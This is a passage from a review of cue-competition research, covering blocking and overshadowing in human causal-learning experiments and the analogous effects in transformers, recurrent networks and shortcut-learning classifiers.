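By the end of training, people predicted shock more reliably from a color alone than from a character alone. If ease of learning measures salience, colors were the more salient cue and should have been overshadowed less than characters. They were, but only in the group that saw each sign for one second before having to respond, where colors lost 10 points to overshadowing and characters lost 21. In the group that had nine seconds, colors lost 19 points and characters lost 17.

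Beckers, De Houwer and colleagues tested blocking by giving the allergy task to 88 students in *Outcome Additivity and Outcome Maximality Influence Cue Competition in Human Causal Learning* (2005). Some students first saw cheese alone cause a reaction of strength 5, and then saw cheese and nuts together cause the same reaction. Fish and mushrooms, which appeared only as a pair, also caused a reaction of 5 and served as the comparison. Blocking would mean that students rated nuts lower than fish or mushrooms.

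Before this, the students had learned how strongly a patient reacted to eggs, bacon and toast. For one group, two of these foods caused a reaction of 5 when eaten separately and 10 when eaten together, so their effects added up. For the other group, the same two foods caused a reaction of 5 whether the patient ate one or both. The third food caused a reaction of 10 for this group, so that both groups saw strong reactions equally often.

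Blocking was very large in the first group, about 2.2 standard deviations as calculated from the published test statistics. In the second group it was about 0.3. Both groups had the same training with cheese, nuts, fish and mushrooms, so the difference came from what they had learned about other foods.

### Two explanations of blocking

On the error-driven account, nuts get a low rating because cheese already predicts the reaction and leaves little prediction error to learn from. Background knowledge can affect this process by giving a cue some associative strength before training or by changing its salience. But under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, lessons about eggs and bacon cannot change what a person learns about nuts.

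The other account treats blocking as an inference about causes. Cheese alone causes a reaction of 5. If nuts also caused a reaction, the two together should cause a stronger one. The reaction to both is still 5, so nuts are probably harmless. On this account, a learner's general beliefs about how causes combine can change its conclusion about a particular cue, even one it has never seen.

The inference assumes that the effects of causes add up and that a stronger reaction would have been visible. Beckers and colleagues tested the second assumption in an experiment with 93 other students, all of whom first saw reactions of up to 10. For one group, the foods then caused reactions of 10, so an additional effect of nuts might not have shown. For the other group, the foods caused reactions of 5. Blocking was about three times as large in the group that saw the weaker reactions.

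The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. A weaker outcome has a lower λ, which shrinks the strengths of the blocked cue and its control in proportion. In one of the researchers' simulations, halving λ reduces the gap between the two from about 0.41 to 0.21.

Cheng's "power PC" theory of causal judgment expresses the visibility problem as a formula. It estimates the power of B to cause an outcome when A is also present:

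power of B = [P(outcome with A and B) − P(outcome with A alone)] / [1 − P(outcome with A alone)]

If the outcome follows A on 80% of trials and adding B makes no difference, the power of B is 0/0.2, or zero. If the outcome always follows A, the formula gives 0/0, and nobody can tell whether B does anything. The theory is about how often an outcome occurs rather than how strong it is, so it fits the allergy result only by analogy. It also doesn't obviously explain how eggs and bacon could affect a judgment about nuts.

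In another experiment, seventy-two students completed the blocking training before learning whether the effects of other foods added up. Blocking was nearly twice as large in students who learned that the effects did add up. This is difficult to explain if blocking is entirely a failure to learn about nuts during training. It also counts against Livesey and Boakes's proposal that people who have seen effects fail to add up treat each pair of foods as a single pattern, because that habit would have to form before the blocking training to affect it.

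Beckers and colleagues also reversed the two phases, so that 96 students saw cheese and nuts together before learning about cheese alone. When cheese alone caused the reaction, students lowered their rating of nuts only if they had learned that effects add up. When cheese alone caused no reaction, they raised their rating of nuts whatever they had learned about adding effects. A reasoner should do this, because if cheese is harmless, nuts must have caused the earlier reactions.

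The inference account doesn't explain all of the results. A little blocking remained in the original order even when people had learned that effects don't add up, and it disappeared when the phases were reversed. Beckers and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to nuts because cheese already predicted the reaction, which would not happen if both foods were new. People might also have copied a simple rule from the eggs and bacon, such as "if a pair causes the same reaction as one of its members, the other member causes it too." This would be cruder than reasoning about causes, but it doesn't explain the effect of the strongest reaction.

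Beckers and colleagues also cite evidence suggesting that blocking takes effort. It depends on how difficult a second task is, and it seems to appear only in people who can afterward give the appropriate reasoning. But rats have shown similar effects of additivity and of maximum outcomes, so these results do not clearly separate people who reason from animals that associate.

### Features that mattered before

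Learners can also carry over knowledge about which kinds of feature are useful. A second experiment in the study of colors and Chinese characters tested this. People first learned about a separate set of signs, each with a color and a character. In one group only the color indicated whether a shock would follow, in another only the character did, and in a third only the combination did. The overshadowing training then used new colors and characters. The table shows how many points lower people rated a cue when it had signaled shock in a compound rather than alone.

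| What mattered in the earlier signs | Loss for colors | Loss for characters |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Character | 29.0 | 5.4 |
| The combination | 25.7 | 21.6 |

A cue was largely protected from overshadowing if it belonged to the category that had mattered before. In the character group, people even rated the new character above the color it had appeared with (72 to 61), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Someone forecasting from ease of learning alone would have picked color in all three groups and been wrong about the character group.

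These figures come only from people who said they had used the strategy their earlier training encouraged. That selection may have exaggerated the pattern, because in the first experiment, people who said they mainly used color showed little overshadowing of colors even without earlier training. But the reported strategies differed greatly between the randomly assigned groups. Of the 72 people in the character group who passed the quality checks, 44 said they had relied mainly on characters, compared with none of the 64 in the color group. Some may have been describing the earlier signs rather than the new ones, since the question didn't distinguish between them.

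This carryover could occur because the learner believes that characters are the kind of thing that matters on this machine, or because it has learned to attend to them, as Mackintosh's theory allows. On either account, expectations about which kinds of feature matter can override physical salience, so a forecaster needs to know what the learner has found useful before. This is especially important for language models, which have learned a great deal before anyone trains them on a particular task.

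Meaning can also make a cue salient, but its effect on blocking is unsettled. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* describes an allergy experiment by Le Pelley, Beesley and Griffiths in which the blocked cue was either striking, such as a snake, or ordinary, such as a cucumber. The gap between the blocked cue and its control was larger for striking cues, although the researchers had expected these cues to resist blocking. Denton and Kruschke had found the reverse with cues of high and low salience. As in Fixman and colleagues' simulations, a larger gap need not mean proportionally stronger blocking.

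### The effect of timing

Several experiments have found that overshadowing depends on how soon the outcome follows the cues. Alcalá, Miller and colleagues (2023) review some of them in *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure*. In *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events*, people showed overshadowing when an unpleasant outcome followed the cues immediately, but not when it followed after a gap. In another study, people judged whether their own actions produced an outcome. An extra signal weakened the action's judged influence when the outcome came two seconds later and strengthened it when the delay was six seconds.

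The new experiments did not reproduce this pattern. Participants watched rapid streams in which one or two shapes flashed for a tenth of a second. A picture of an object usually followed, either immediately or after a gap of half a second to a second. Participants then rated how closely one shape and the object were related. Each experiment analyzed data from 25 to 30 people, and overshadowing appeared in four of the five. The gap lowered ratings in most of the experiments that included one, but it did not reliably change the amount of overshadowing.

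Overshadowing was weak or absent in the two experiments with longer pauses between trials. The experimenters had also changed other settings, and in rats longer pauses have tended to increase overshadowing. Timing can matter, but a forecaster can't reliably predict from these results whether longer pauses will strengthen or weaken overshadowing in a new task.

Time to think may have a separate effect. Alcalá and colleagues also describe work by Vadillo and Matute, who found clear blocking when people had plenty of time to respond. Under time pressure, people responded more to the blocked cue than to its control. This would make sense if blocking depends on an inference that takes time.

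### Learning without being asked to

If blocking comes from deliberate reasoning, it should weaken when people have no reason to work out what predicts what, but it should survive if it comes from an automatic response to prediction error. Schmidt and De Houwer tested this in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning* (2019) with a task in which people pressed a key to report the color of a word, a shape, or a word inside a shape. Each word or shape appeared in one color 80% of the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. People respond faster when a word appears in its usual color, even if they haven't noticed the pattern, so the difference in speed measures how much they have learned.

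The first experiment, with 139 people, tested for overshadowing. At test, the words and shapes appeared separately and no longer predicted the color. With words, people responded faster to the usual color by 31 milliseconds if they had trained only on words, and by 36 milliseconds if they had trained on words and shapes together. With shapes, the difference was 42 milliseconds after training only on shapes and 37 milliseconds after training on both. The response times were about three times as probable without overshadowing as with it, while the errors were inconclusive.

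The second experiment tested for blocking in 1,240 people, a total obtained by adding up the listed groups. Some first learned about words and then saw words inside shapes, while others started with shapes. Without instructions to learn, the advantage was no smaller for the added cue than for the first one. In another condition, an extra page asked people to work out which words and shapes went with which colors. Blocking then appeared in the errors, with weaker signs of it in the response times. A direct comparison of the two conditions gave only modest evidence that the instructions increased blocking.

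People had twice as many trials with the first cue as with the added one, which made blocking easy to find, so its absence in uninstructed people is more convincing. There was one apparent exception. When asked afterward which color went with each cue, uninstructed people were right 56% of the time for the first cue and about 52% for the added cue. That difference may be due to blocking or just to the extra training with the first cue.

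Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people do learn about the added cue, but that reasoning suppresses what they have learned when they are working out what predicts what. They also acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect, and that a longer first phase or cues from different senses might produce blocking without instructions.

*Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition* reports similar failures in a different kind of learning. Participants watched cartoon people appear with an apple or a donut, with no instruction except to pay attention, and later rated how healthy each person seemed. They rated the people shown with the apple as healthier, by 0.68 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second. They also thought these people were more athletic, educated and organized, but less humorous.

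The first experiment, with 245 participants, found no blocking. When a newcomer joined someone who had already appeared with the apple, participants rated the newcomer slightly healthier than the control, which is the opposite of blocking. The second, with 213 participants, found that people shown in pairs took on the attribute as much as people shown alone. The data were about 11 times as probable without overshadowing as with it.

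The inference account can explain this result. People who believe that a character predicts the apple have little use for a second predictor, but people who believe only that the two go together have no reason to discount a companion who also appears with an apple. However, this explanation can fit either outcome, depending on which belief people hold, so it makes a prediction only if the experimenter measures that belief before testing for blocking. Alternatively, each character may simply have come to remind people of the food. This kind of learning may depend on how often things occur together rather than on prediction error.

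### Finding a hidden place

Spatial tasks record where people go rather than what they say. In *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, Deery and Commins (2025) had 60 people search a virtual circular pool for a hidden target. One group had eight trials with a bright light on the north wall, then eight with a green square added on the east wall. The two landmarks were equally far from the target. A second group trained only with the two landmarks together, and a third started with a different landmark. All three groups then searched for 60 seconds with only the green square to guide them.

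Associative theories predict that the light will block the square. Cognitive map theory says that people build an internal map of a place, and predicts that they will add the square to the map and use it. The blocked group spent 54% of its time in the correct quarter of the pool, compared with 59% and 46% in the other groups. Chance would be 25%, so people in the blocked group had learned to use the square.

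With 20 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People varied so much that the difference between the first two groups is compatible with a true loss of 15 percentage points. The first phase was also short. Deery and Commins reply that people had clearly learned the task, but Sanderson and colleagues' mice had also stopped improving on their first cue before that cue could block a second one.

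Other spatial experiments have found competition between cues. Hamilton and Sutherland found blocking in a similar virtual pool, where people had 20 trials with four landmarks and then 12 trials with four more added. In 2023, Deery and Commins found that a landmark close to the target overshadowed a more distant one so strongly that people searched at chance when only the distant one remained. People also learned more slowly when trained with a distant landmark alone, so in this case the speed of learning about each cue separately would have predicted which one was overshadowed.

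Deery and Commins propose that landmarks compete when one is nearer the target and otherwise become part of a shared map. The idea fits their two experiments, but one tested overshadowing and the other blocking, so distance was not the only difference. A better test would vary the distance within a single blocking experiment. Hardt and colleagues found that instructions can change the amount of blocking in spatial tasks.

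Prior experience affects where people search, too. Buckley, Smith and Haselgrove taught people to find a goal using either landmarks or the shape of an arena. In a new arena with different landmarks and a different shape, people kept using the kind of cue that had worked before. This extends the result with colors and characters, which was measured with ratings, to movement.

### From ratings to actions

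A participant might give nuts a low rating because they are confident that nuts are harmless, or because they have no idea, since the patient never ate nuts alone. The first kind of participant might serve the patient nuts, while the second might avoid them to be safe. An experimenter could tell the two apart by asking how sure they are, or by making them choose a meal with something at stake.

Instructed tasks show what people conclude when they are trying to identify a cause. The color-naming experiments suggest that these tasks are a poor guide to what controls a quick or habitual response. The instructed participants showed blocking, but there was no sign of it in the uninstructed group's response times.

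Ratings of separate cues also don't show which cue a person will follow when the cues predict different outcomes. After seeing each sign for nine seconds, people gave the color and the character that had together signaled shock an average rating of 65 each. Only a test that put the two cues in conflict would show whether some people always followed the color.

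## Conditioning procedures applied to neural networks

Researchers who run a blocking experiment on an artificial network can look up its learning rule, which they cannot do with a rat. But a network that processes sequences, such as a language model, learns in two ways. In-weights learning happens during training, which changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In-context learning can happen after training, when the network picks up an association from its current input while its weights stay the same.

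### What a linear attention layer stores

Qiao's experiments test in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attention layers let a transformer use earlier items in a sequence. A linear attention layer combines the items processed so far into one table of numbers, called the state. For each item, the network computes a key, which acts as a label, and a value, the content stored under that label. To retrieve a value, it computes a query and multiplies it by the table, which returns the values whose keys resemble the query. In a conditioning experiment, the key represents the cues, the value represents the outcome, and the table holds the associative strengths.

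Suppose the key is (1, 0) for cue A, (0, 1) for cue B and (1, 1) for both together, and the value is the outcome, 1. The state has two numbers, one for each cue. Plain linear attention multiplies the key by the value and adds the result to the state, so each pairing adds 1 to the number for every cue present. After eight trials with A and eight with A and B together, the number for A is 16 and the number for B is 8. B's number would also be 8 if the first eight trials had used a different cue instead of A. Because the layer only counts pairings, it cannot show blocking.

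DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, multiplies the key by the state to predict the value, subtracts this prediction from the actual value, and stores a fraction of the difference. For the key (1, 1), the prediction is the sum of the two strengths, so the difference is a prediction error and the update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. With a fraction of 0.3, the same 16 trials reproduce the earlier blocking example, in which B ends at 0.03 instead of 0.5.

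The match is exact for storage but looser for recall, because a trained network can look up a cue with a query that differs from the key under which it stored the cue. The conditioning rules have no equivalent.

### What follows from the rule alone

Qiao separates results that follow from algebra from those that required a measurement. The blocking index for the DeltaNet update follows from algebra. The index is 0.942 for DeltaNet in the example above and exactly zero for plain linear attention. Simulations at five learning rates matched the formula to within one part in ten million, but this only confirms the arithmetic and isn't evidence that a trained network will show blocking.

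The formula assumes that the network encodes a compound as the sum of the keys for its parts. If the network instead scales every key to the same length, A and B each enter the compound at about 71% of their usual intensity. A then predicts 94% of the outcome when it appears alone, but only 67% when it appears in the compound. That leaves a third of the outcome for the network to associate with B, and the blocking index falls to 0.67. If animals divide a limited processing capacity among the cues present, as James and Wagner proposed, blocking in animals should be weaker for the same reason.

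### Blocking in trained models

The trained models were tiny, with one or two attention layers, 128 numbers to represent each item, and none of the other processing layers of an ordinary language model. Qiao trained them to recall outcomes from sequences of 4 to 16 random cue-outcome pairs, and presented the blocking procedure only after training, as a new input sequence.

Qiao then presented B alone and measured how closely the model's output matched the outcome in direction. The table compares this measurement, in one-layer models, with simulations of each rule by itself, and includes the summation test described below.

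| Type of attention | What the rule does | Rule by itself | Trained model, B alone | Trained model, summation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear | Counts pairings | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Decaying linear | Counts pairings, with older ones fading | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.040 |
| DeltaNet | Corrects prediction error | 0.942 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| PH-attention | Corrects prediction error at a rate that depends on each cue's history | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
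| Softmax | Averages stored outcomes | 0.000 | – | 0.014 |

Only the two error-correcting rules produced appreciable blocking when B appeared alone. General ability doesn't explain the difference, because the DeltaNet and plain linear models scored about equally on the original recall task (0.82 and 0.85).

The two columns use different scales, so the effect isn't necessarily far smaller in the trained models than in the rule by itself, as it appears to be. Comparing directions ignores the size of the output, so a cue with a strength of 0.03 can point toward the outcome as accurately as one with a strength of 0.5. An index of 0.084 therefore doesn't mean that B kept 92% of its strength.

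The summation test avoids this problem. Qiao presented B together with G, a cue separately trained to predict a different outcome. The output should be a mixture of the two outcomes if B had its normal strength, and closer to G's outcome if B was blocked. The error-correcting rules again scored highest, but the decaying rule, which has no error correction, scored 0.040 with a standard error of 0.014. Part of DeltaNet's score may therefore have a cause other than error correction.

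In two-layer models, the summation test gave 0.109 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for plain linear attention. On the direction of the output to B alone, DeltaNet averaged 0.101 and plain linear attention averaged 0.008. One of DeltaNet's three training runs accounted for much of its average, but all three exceeded the plain linear average.

In these results, each cue used its own separate set of numbers. When every cue used all of the numbers, the direction measure showed essentially no blocking under any rule. Qiao calls this a false negative, which is plausible because the measure does not take size into account. But an experimenter who had run only this version would have concluded that the learning rule made no difference. The correspondence predicts which rules will produce more blocking in these models, but not how much blocking a given measure will show.

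### Softmax attention and the other rules

Most large language models use softmax attention, which keeps every key and value separate. It compares the query with every stored key and returns an average of the values, giving more weight to closer matches. When the query is B, the closest matches are the trials that presented A and B together, and all have the same outcome. Earlier training on A therefore has little effect on the output, so blocking does not occur in the simulation and is close to zero in the trained models.

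This simple description doesn't predict everything a trained softmax model does. If a cue appears equally often with and without the outcome, averaging should halve the response, and it did in the simulation. In trained one-layer models, however, the trials without the outcome removed 99% of the response. The models may have learned to favor recent trials. A larger softmax model could likewise learn to treat a redundant cue differently than these small models do.

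Qiao also trained the rules on a compound in which one cue was three times as intense as the other. DeltaNet responded 3.12 times as strongly to the more intense cue, plain linear attention 3.04 times, and softmax attention equally to both. Qiao calls the unequal responses to cues in the same compound overshadowing. By the definition used earlier, however, plain linear attention shows no overshadowing, because it adds the same amount to B whether or not A is present. A difference in salience can therefore make one cue dominate without competition between them.

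Linear and softmax attention also produce generalization gradients of different shapes. As a test cue becomes less similar to the trained one, the response falls linearly with linear attention. With softmax attention it falls roughly exponentially, unless the trained item dominates the average so strongly that the curve levels off. Gradients in animals and people also tend to be roughly exponential.

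Qiao designed PH-attention based on the Pearce-Hall theory. In one simulation, it learned 1.75 times as fast about a cue whose outcome kept changing as about a reliable one, while DeltaNet learned equally fast about both. But it did no better than DeltaNet on a task that mixed reliable and unreliable cues (0.755 versus 0.759), and training left PH-attention's cue-specific adjustment almost switched off.

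### A recurrent network modeled on the cortex

Vafidis and Rangel (2025), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, simulated conditioning as a change in the connections between neurons, which makes it in-weights learning. Their network is recurrent, so its neurons feed signals back to one another. Each neuron has two compartments, like a common type of cortical cell. The outcome drives one compartment and the cue the other. The cue's connections change until the cue alone makes the neuron fire as the outcome would.

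In experiments with two cues, each cue has its own network, which produces an expectation of the outcome. The model adds the two expectations and subtracts the total from 1 to get a surprise signal, which sets the learning rate in both networks. After 100 trials with the first cue alone, this signal was close to zero and the second cue was blocked. When both cues appeared from the start, their expectations added up to about 1, so neither reached the level it would have reached alone.

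Vafidis and Rangel built the source of blocking and overshadowing, a shared surprise signal, into the learning rule. Without that signal, both cues could come to predict the outcome fully, because each neuron compares only its own two compartments. The simulations show that neurons of this kind can carry out error correction, but not that a cortex-like network would develop it unaided.

To make one cue more salient, the researchers multiplied its input by 1.2. Stronger input produces larger changes in the connections, so this cue was bound to have an advantage, although nobody set the size of that advantage directly. In the overshadowing simulation, one cue became stronger even though the inputs had equal salience, because the random starting connections happened to favor it. Individual differences in which cue dominates, like those between Reynolds's two pigeons, could in principle also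 arise by chance.

Another simulation tested a redundant cue. The outcome occurred on every trial, the first cue appeared on 80% of trials, and the second appeared on 70%, always with the first. The expectation produced by the second cue initially grew at about the same rate as the first cue's, but eventually fell to zero. Vafidis and Rangel emphasize that they did nothing to bias the network toward this result, but the summed error is enough to explain it, because strengths of 1 and 0 are the only ones that predict the outcome both with and without the second cue. The redundant cue took much longer to fade than the network usually took to learn an association, so a test partway through training would have found that both cues still had control.

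### Conditioning language models

Some recent studies have adapted conditioning procedures for language models, but they pair each outcome with a single cue. In *ImplicitMemBench*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models conversations in which a cue, such as a type of file, repeatedly came with a consequence, such as an error. The cue returned after two unrelated turns, and only the model's first response counted. The models, most of them from 2025, scored between 36% and 70%, while five doctoral students all scored 100%.

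Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, repeated a pair of words or word fragments until a model could predict the second from the first. All six models reached 90% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy later declined in two of them, after about 40 repetitions in one and 3,000 in the other. None of the conditioning rules predicts that more pairings would weaken an association.

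In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the Rescorla-Wagner equation to describe how language models weigh a mixture of good and bad information. When one piece of fake news was added to twenty accurate passages, the quality of GPT-4o's responses fell by 23%. The adapted equation predicts this sensitivity because it gives the largest boost to whichever kind of information has the least influence so far. However, it assumes that the strengths always add up to the maximum, at which point the original rule would predict no learning. They avoid this by changing the weight of the competing cues, so the formula depends on each cue's own strength. Its fit to the models' responses is therefore not evidence for the shared prediction error that produces blocking.

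### Why one timescale does not settle the other

A softmax transformer that shows no blocking in context might still show it during training. Its weights change by gradient descent, which is equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner rule in the simple case where a learner adds up fixed inputs. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level through changes in its weights, so Qiao's in-context measurements don't directly predict its behavior.

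Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, compared learning in context with learning in weights using items with two features. Items AX and AW had one label and BW had another, so the first feature was enough to determine the label. The test item was BX, which shares B with BW and X with AX.

When small transformers had learned the labels in their weights, they always gave BX the same label as BW, as the first feature indicates. When they had the same kind of information only in context, they chose the two labels equally often. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the in-weights result, although Chan and colleagues do not make this comparison. If the labels are scored as 1 and −1 and the features are equally salient, A ends with a strength of 1, B with −1, and X and W with zero. The in-context result is closer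 to what softmax averaging would give, since BX is equally similar to AX and BW.

Unlike the small transformers, a language model with 70 billion parameters relied partly on the predictive feature in context, and it favored color over shape when neither was more predictive. A model with one billion parameters did not favor the predictive feature. Chan and colleagues also got a small transformer to follow the predictive feature in context by first training it on sequences that required this. Earlier training can therefore change which feature a network generalizes along in context, which is another reason to be cautious about applying Qiao's results to large models.

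Repetition and order can also affect in-context and in-weights learning differently. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating examples worsened in-context learning but not fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), mixing different kinds of example helped in-weights learning, while grouping them by kind could help in-context learning. Researchers also call this grouping "blocking", but it is unrelated to Kamin's effect. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that models could generalize more flexibly from information in context than from fine-tuning on the same information, with exceptions.

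Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, conditioned a language model by retraining it on altered data, and compared the effect to Pavlov's bell. In one stage of the model's original training data, 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples began with the word "okay." They replaced it with "chicken" throughout that stage and retrained the model. When they then forced answers to begin with "Chicken," the model solved 37% of a set of math problems, compared with 2% without the replacement.

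After retraining, "okay" still worked just as well when the researchers supplied it, probably because the model had learned to associate the word with reasoning at an earlier stage. But the model almost never began an answer with "okay" unprompted. Because "chicken" replaced "okay" and the two never formed a compound, the new cue's success does not show that blocking failed. A test of blocking would keep "okay," add "chicken" beside it, and compare the result with a model that had no earlier training on "okay" as a cue for reasoning.

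## Classifiers trained on two features that both give the answer

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to a category, such as "waterbird" or "landbird." Like the CoinRun agent, it learns by changing its weights. Researchers can build its training examples so that two features both indicate the category.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) first made the explicit comparison between shortcut learning and animal experiments in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They equate shortcut learning with what psychologists call "unintended cue learning," in which an animal solves a task using a cue the experimenter had not intended. In their example, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall color, although rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odor. One of the researchers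 heard the story in a conversation in the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues mention blocking only in a footnote, as a phenomenon related to networks that base a decision on a single pixel and ignore everything else. Overshadowing is a closer match to their examples, in which the competing features are all present from the start of training. In one example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It could have used shape, size or location. When the researchers varied the location, its accuracy fell to chance.

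### Planting two features

In the experiment that corresponds to overshadowing, researchers add two features to the training examples, controlling how well each one predicts the category and how easy it is to extract. They train a network, then test it on examples in which the two features indicate different categories.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images of objects that varied in shape, color and texture. In some training sets, two of these features predicted the category perfectly and the third was irrelevant. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to decode each feature from the network's internal activity. Color was easier to decode than shape when both had predicted the category, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two had. In one type of network, the less decodable of the two predictive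 features was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before any training.

Other networks learned to classify shape while color and texture varied independently of it. These networks are the comparison group needed to test for overshadowing. Training made shape easier to decode in them, but could make it harder to decode in networks for which color was equally useful. However, a feature could be easy to decode without affecting the network's answers.

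The researchers also had a measure of salience from before training, which was how easily each feature could be decoded from an untrained network. Color was easiest, followed by shape and then texture, so this order would have predicted which feature the trained networks favored in both pairs. Guessing would get both pairs right a quarter of the time, but the order was the same in two types of network.

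A third comparison tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature or a more reliable hard one. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. A single layer could compute the easy feature but not the hard one. The hard feature matched the category on 90% of examples. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched on only 80%.

That network had just 256 training examples, which may have mattered. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A complicated rule takes more bits to write down, but each example it predicts well then takes fewer bits. Suppose a simple rule needs 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, and a complicated one needs 1,000 bits plus 0.2 bits per example. The complicated rule gives the shorter description once there are more than 3,000 examples.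 In the experiments, networks switched from one feature to another at about the predicted dataset sizes. A forecast based on salience may therefore fail with more training data.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated predictivity from availability more carefully. Predictivity is the probability that a feature alone indicates the right category, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. They call the more available but less predictive feature the shortcut, and the other the core feature.

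Each example had one randomly drawn number for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Each feature's numbers had a positive average in one category and an equally large negative average in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A feature's predictivity is the chance that its sign matches the category, so an average of 1.28 gives 90% and 1.04 gives 85%.

The network received 100 numbers that mixed the two features:

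input = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and the core feature, and w_s and w_c are fixed random directions. Raising α_s amplifies the shortcut without making it more informative. Passing a feature through random nonlinear layers reduces its availability by making it harder to recover.

They tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features disagreed. Each network received a reliance score, which was 1 if its decisions followed only the shortcut and −1 if they followed only the core feature. To get the shortcut bias, they subtracted the score of a statistically optimal classifier from the network's score.

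The subtraction matters because some reliance on the shortcut can be justified. In these data, the two features also had a correlation of 0.6 within each category. If m_s and m_c are their averages, the optimal weights are proportional to m_s − 0.6m_c for the shortcut and m_c − 0.6m_s for the core feature. When the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the core feature's optimal weight is about two and a half times the shortcut's. If the shortcut's predictivity falls to about 78%, its optimal weight is zero, although it is still right far more often than chance.

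When both features had 90% predictivity, eight-layer networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias. In images of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features, a standard image network also relied more on the larger shape. When the shortcut shape was four times as available as the other, the network relied more on it even when its color was less predictive.

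### What one hidden layer changes

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, which only multiply and add. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. The units could be ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, or units with a smooth S-shaped response.

A linear model can compensate for an amplified shortcut. If the shortcut is 32 times as large in the input, a weight 1/32 as large gives it the same influence. Training can find that weight because the features are wrong on different examples, so only one combination of weights has the smallest error. When two features always agree, many combinations fit equally well, and the more intense feature contributes most of the prediction even in a linear model, as calculated earlier for cues of unequal intensity.

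To explain the nonlinear case, the researchers analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If a is a feature's availability and m its average, the direction of the bias is the sign of:

(a₁²m₁² − a₂²m₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

A positive sign means a bias toward the more available feature. If the two features are equally predictive, the sign is always positive. If feature 1 is twice as available, the bias reverses once m₂ is more than twice m₁. For example, if feature 1 has a predictivity of 69%, feature 2 needs more than 84% to reverse the bias.

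According to the same analysis, linear networks have no bias at all, but this conclusion needs a qualification. The analysis assumes almost no variation within a category, so the features rarely disagree. Under that assumption, the equations still give each feature an influence proportional to the square of its availability, as in the earlier calculation. This doesn't show up in the analysis because its measure excludes changes in the overall size of the output, and in the linear case the measure shows no other change. The simulations don't have this problem because their features often disagreed.

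### Tests on natural images

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to classify the birds. The bird itself indicated the right category on 99% of training images. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. An optimal classifier was much less sensitive to the background. They found a similar pattern when they trained the network to predict whether celebrities in photographs had been labeled "attractive". It was too sensitive to whether they were smiling.

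The researchers infer from this excess that the background is more available than the bird. By itself, that inference is circular, like judging a cue's salience from its success. Their next experiment is better evidence because it tested a prediction that could have failed. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took out the background's color, expecting each change to make the background less available. Each change made the network more accurate on birds that conflicted with their backgrounds.

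### How far salience and validity carry over

Availability corresponds roughly to salience, and predictivity to validity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines them in a simple condition for which feature a network learns first. The shortcut comes first if:

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c

β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core features, and p is how often the shortcut agrees with the category. A shortcut that agrees 90% of the time therefore needs to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. This resembles the start of learning under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, where salience and the frequency of reward jointly determine how fast a cue gains strength.

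The correspondence fails in at least three ways. One is that validity compares a cue with the other cues present, whereas predictivity describes a feature alone. For example, the shortcut had a predictivity of 78%, but a classifier should have given it no weight once the core feature was available.

The second failure comes at the end of training. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, salience stops mattering once enough trials have separated the cues, but Hermann and colleagues' nonlinear networks still favored the available feature after 100 passes through data in which the features often disagreed. Much longer training might have reduced this bias.

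Availability depends on the learner as well as on the input. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the location of the stars and moons. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with simpler, fully connected networks on features that depend on whether a hidden subset of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Such features are harder to find in longer strings. The transformers coped better with unreliable features, while the simpler networks were better at learning complex ones when given more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. Still, a ranking of features from one kind of network may be wrong for another, just as rats' ranking of taste and sight was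 wrong for birds.

### Gradient starvation

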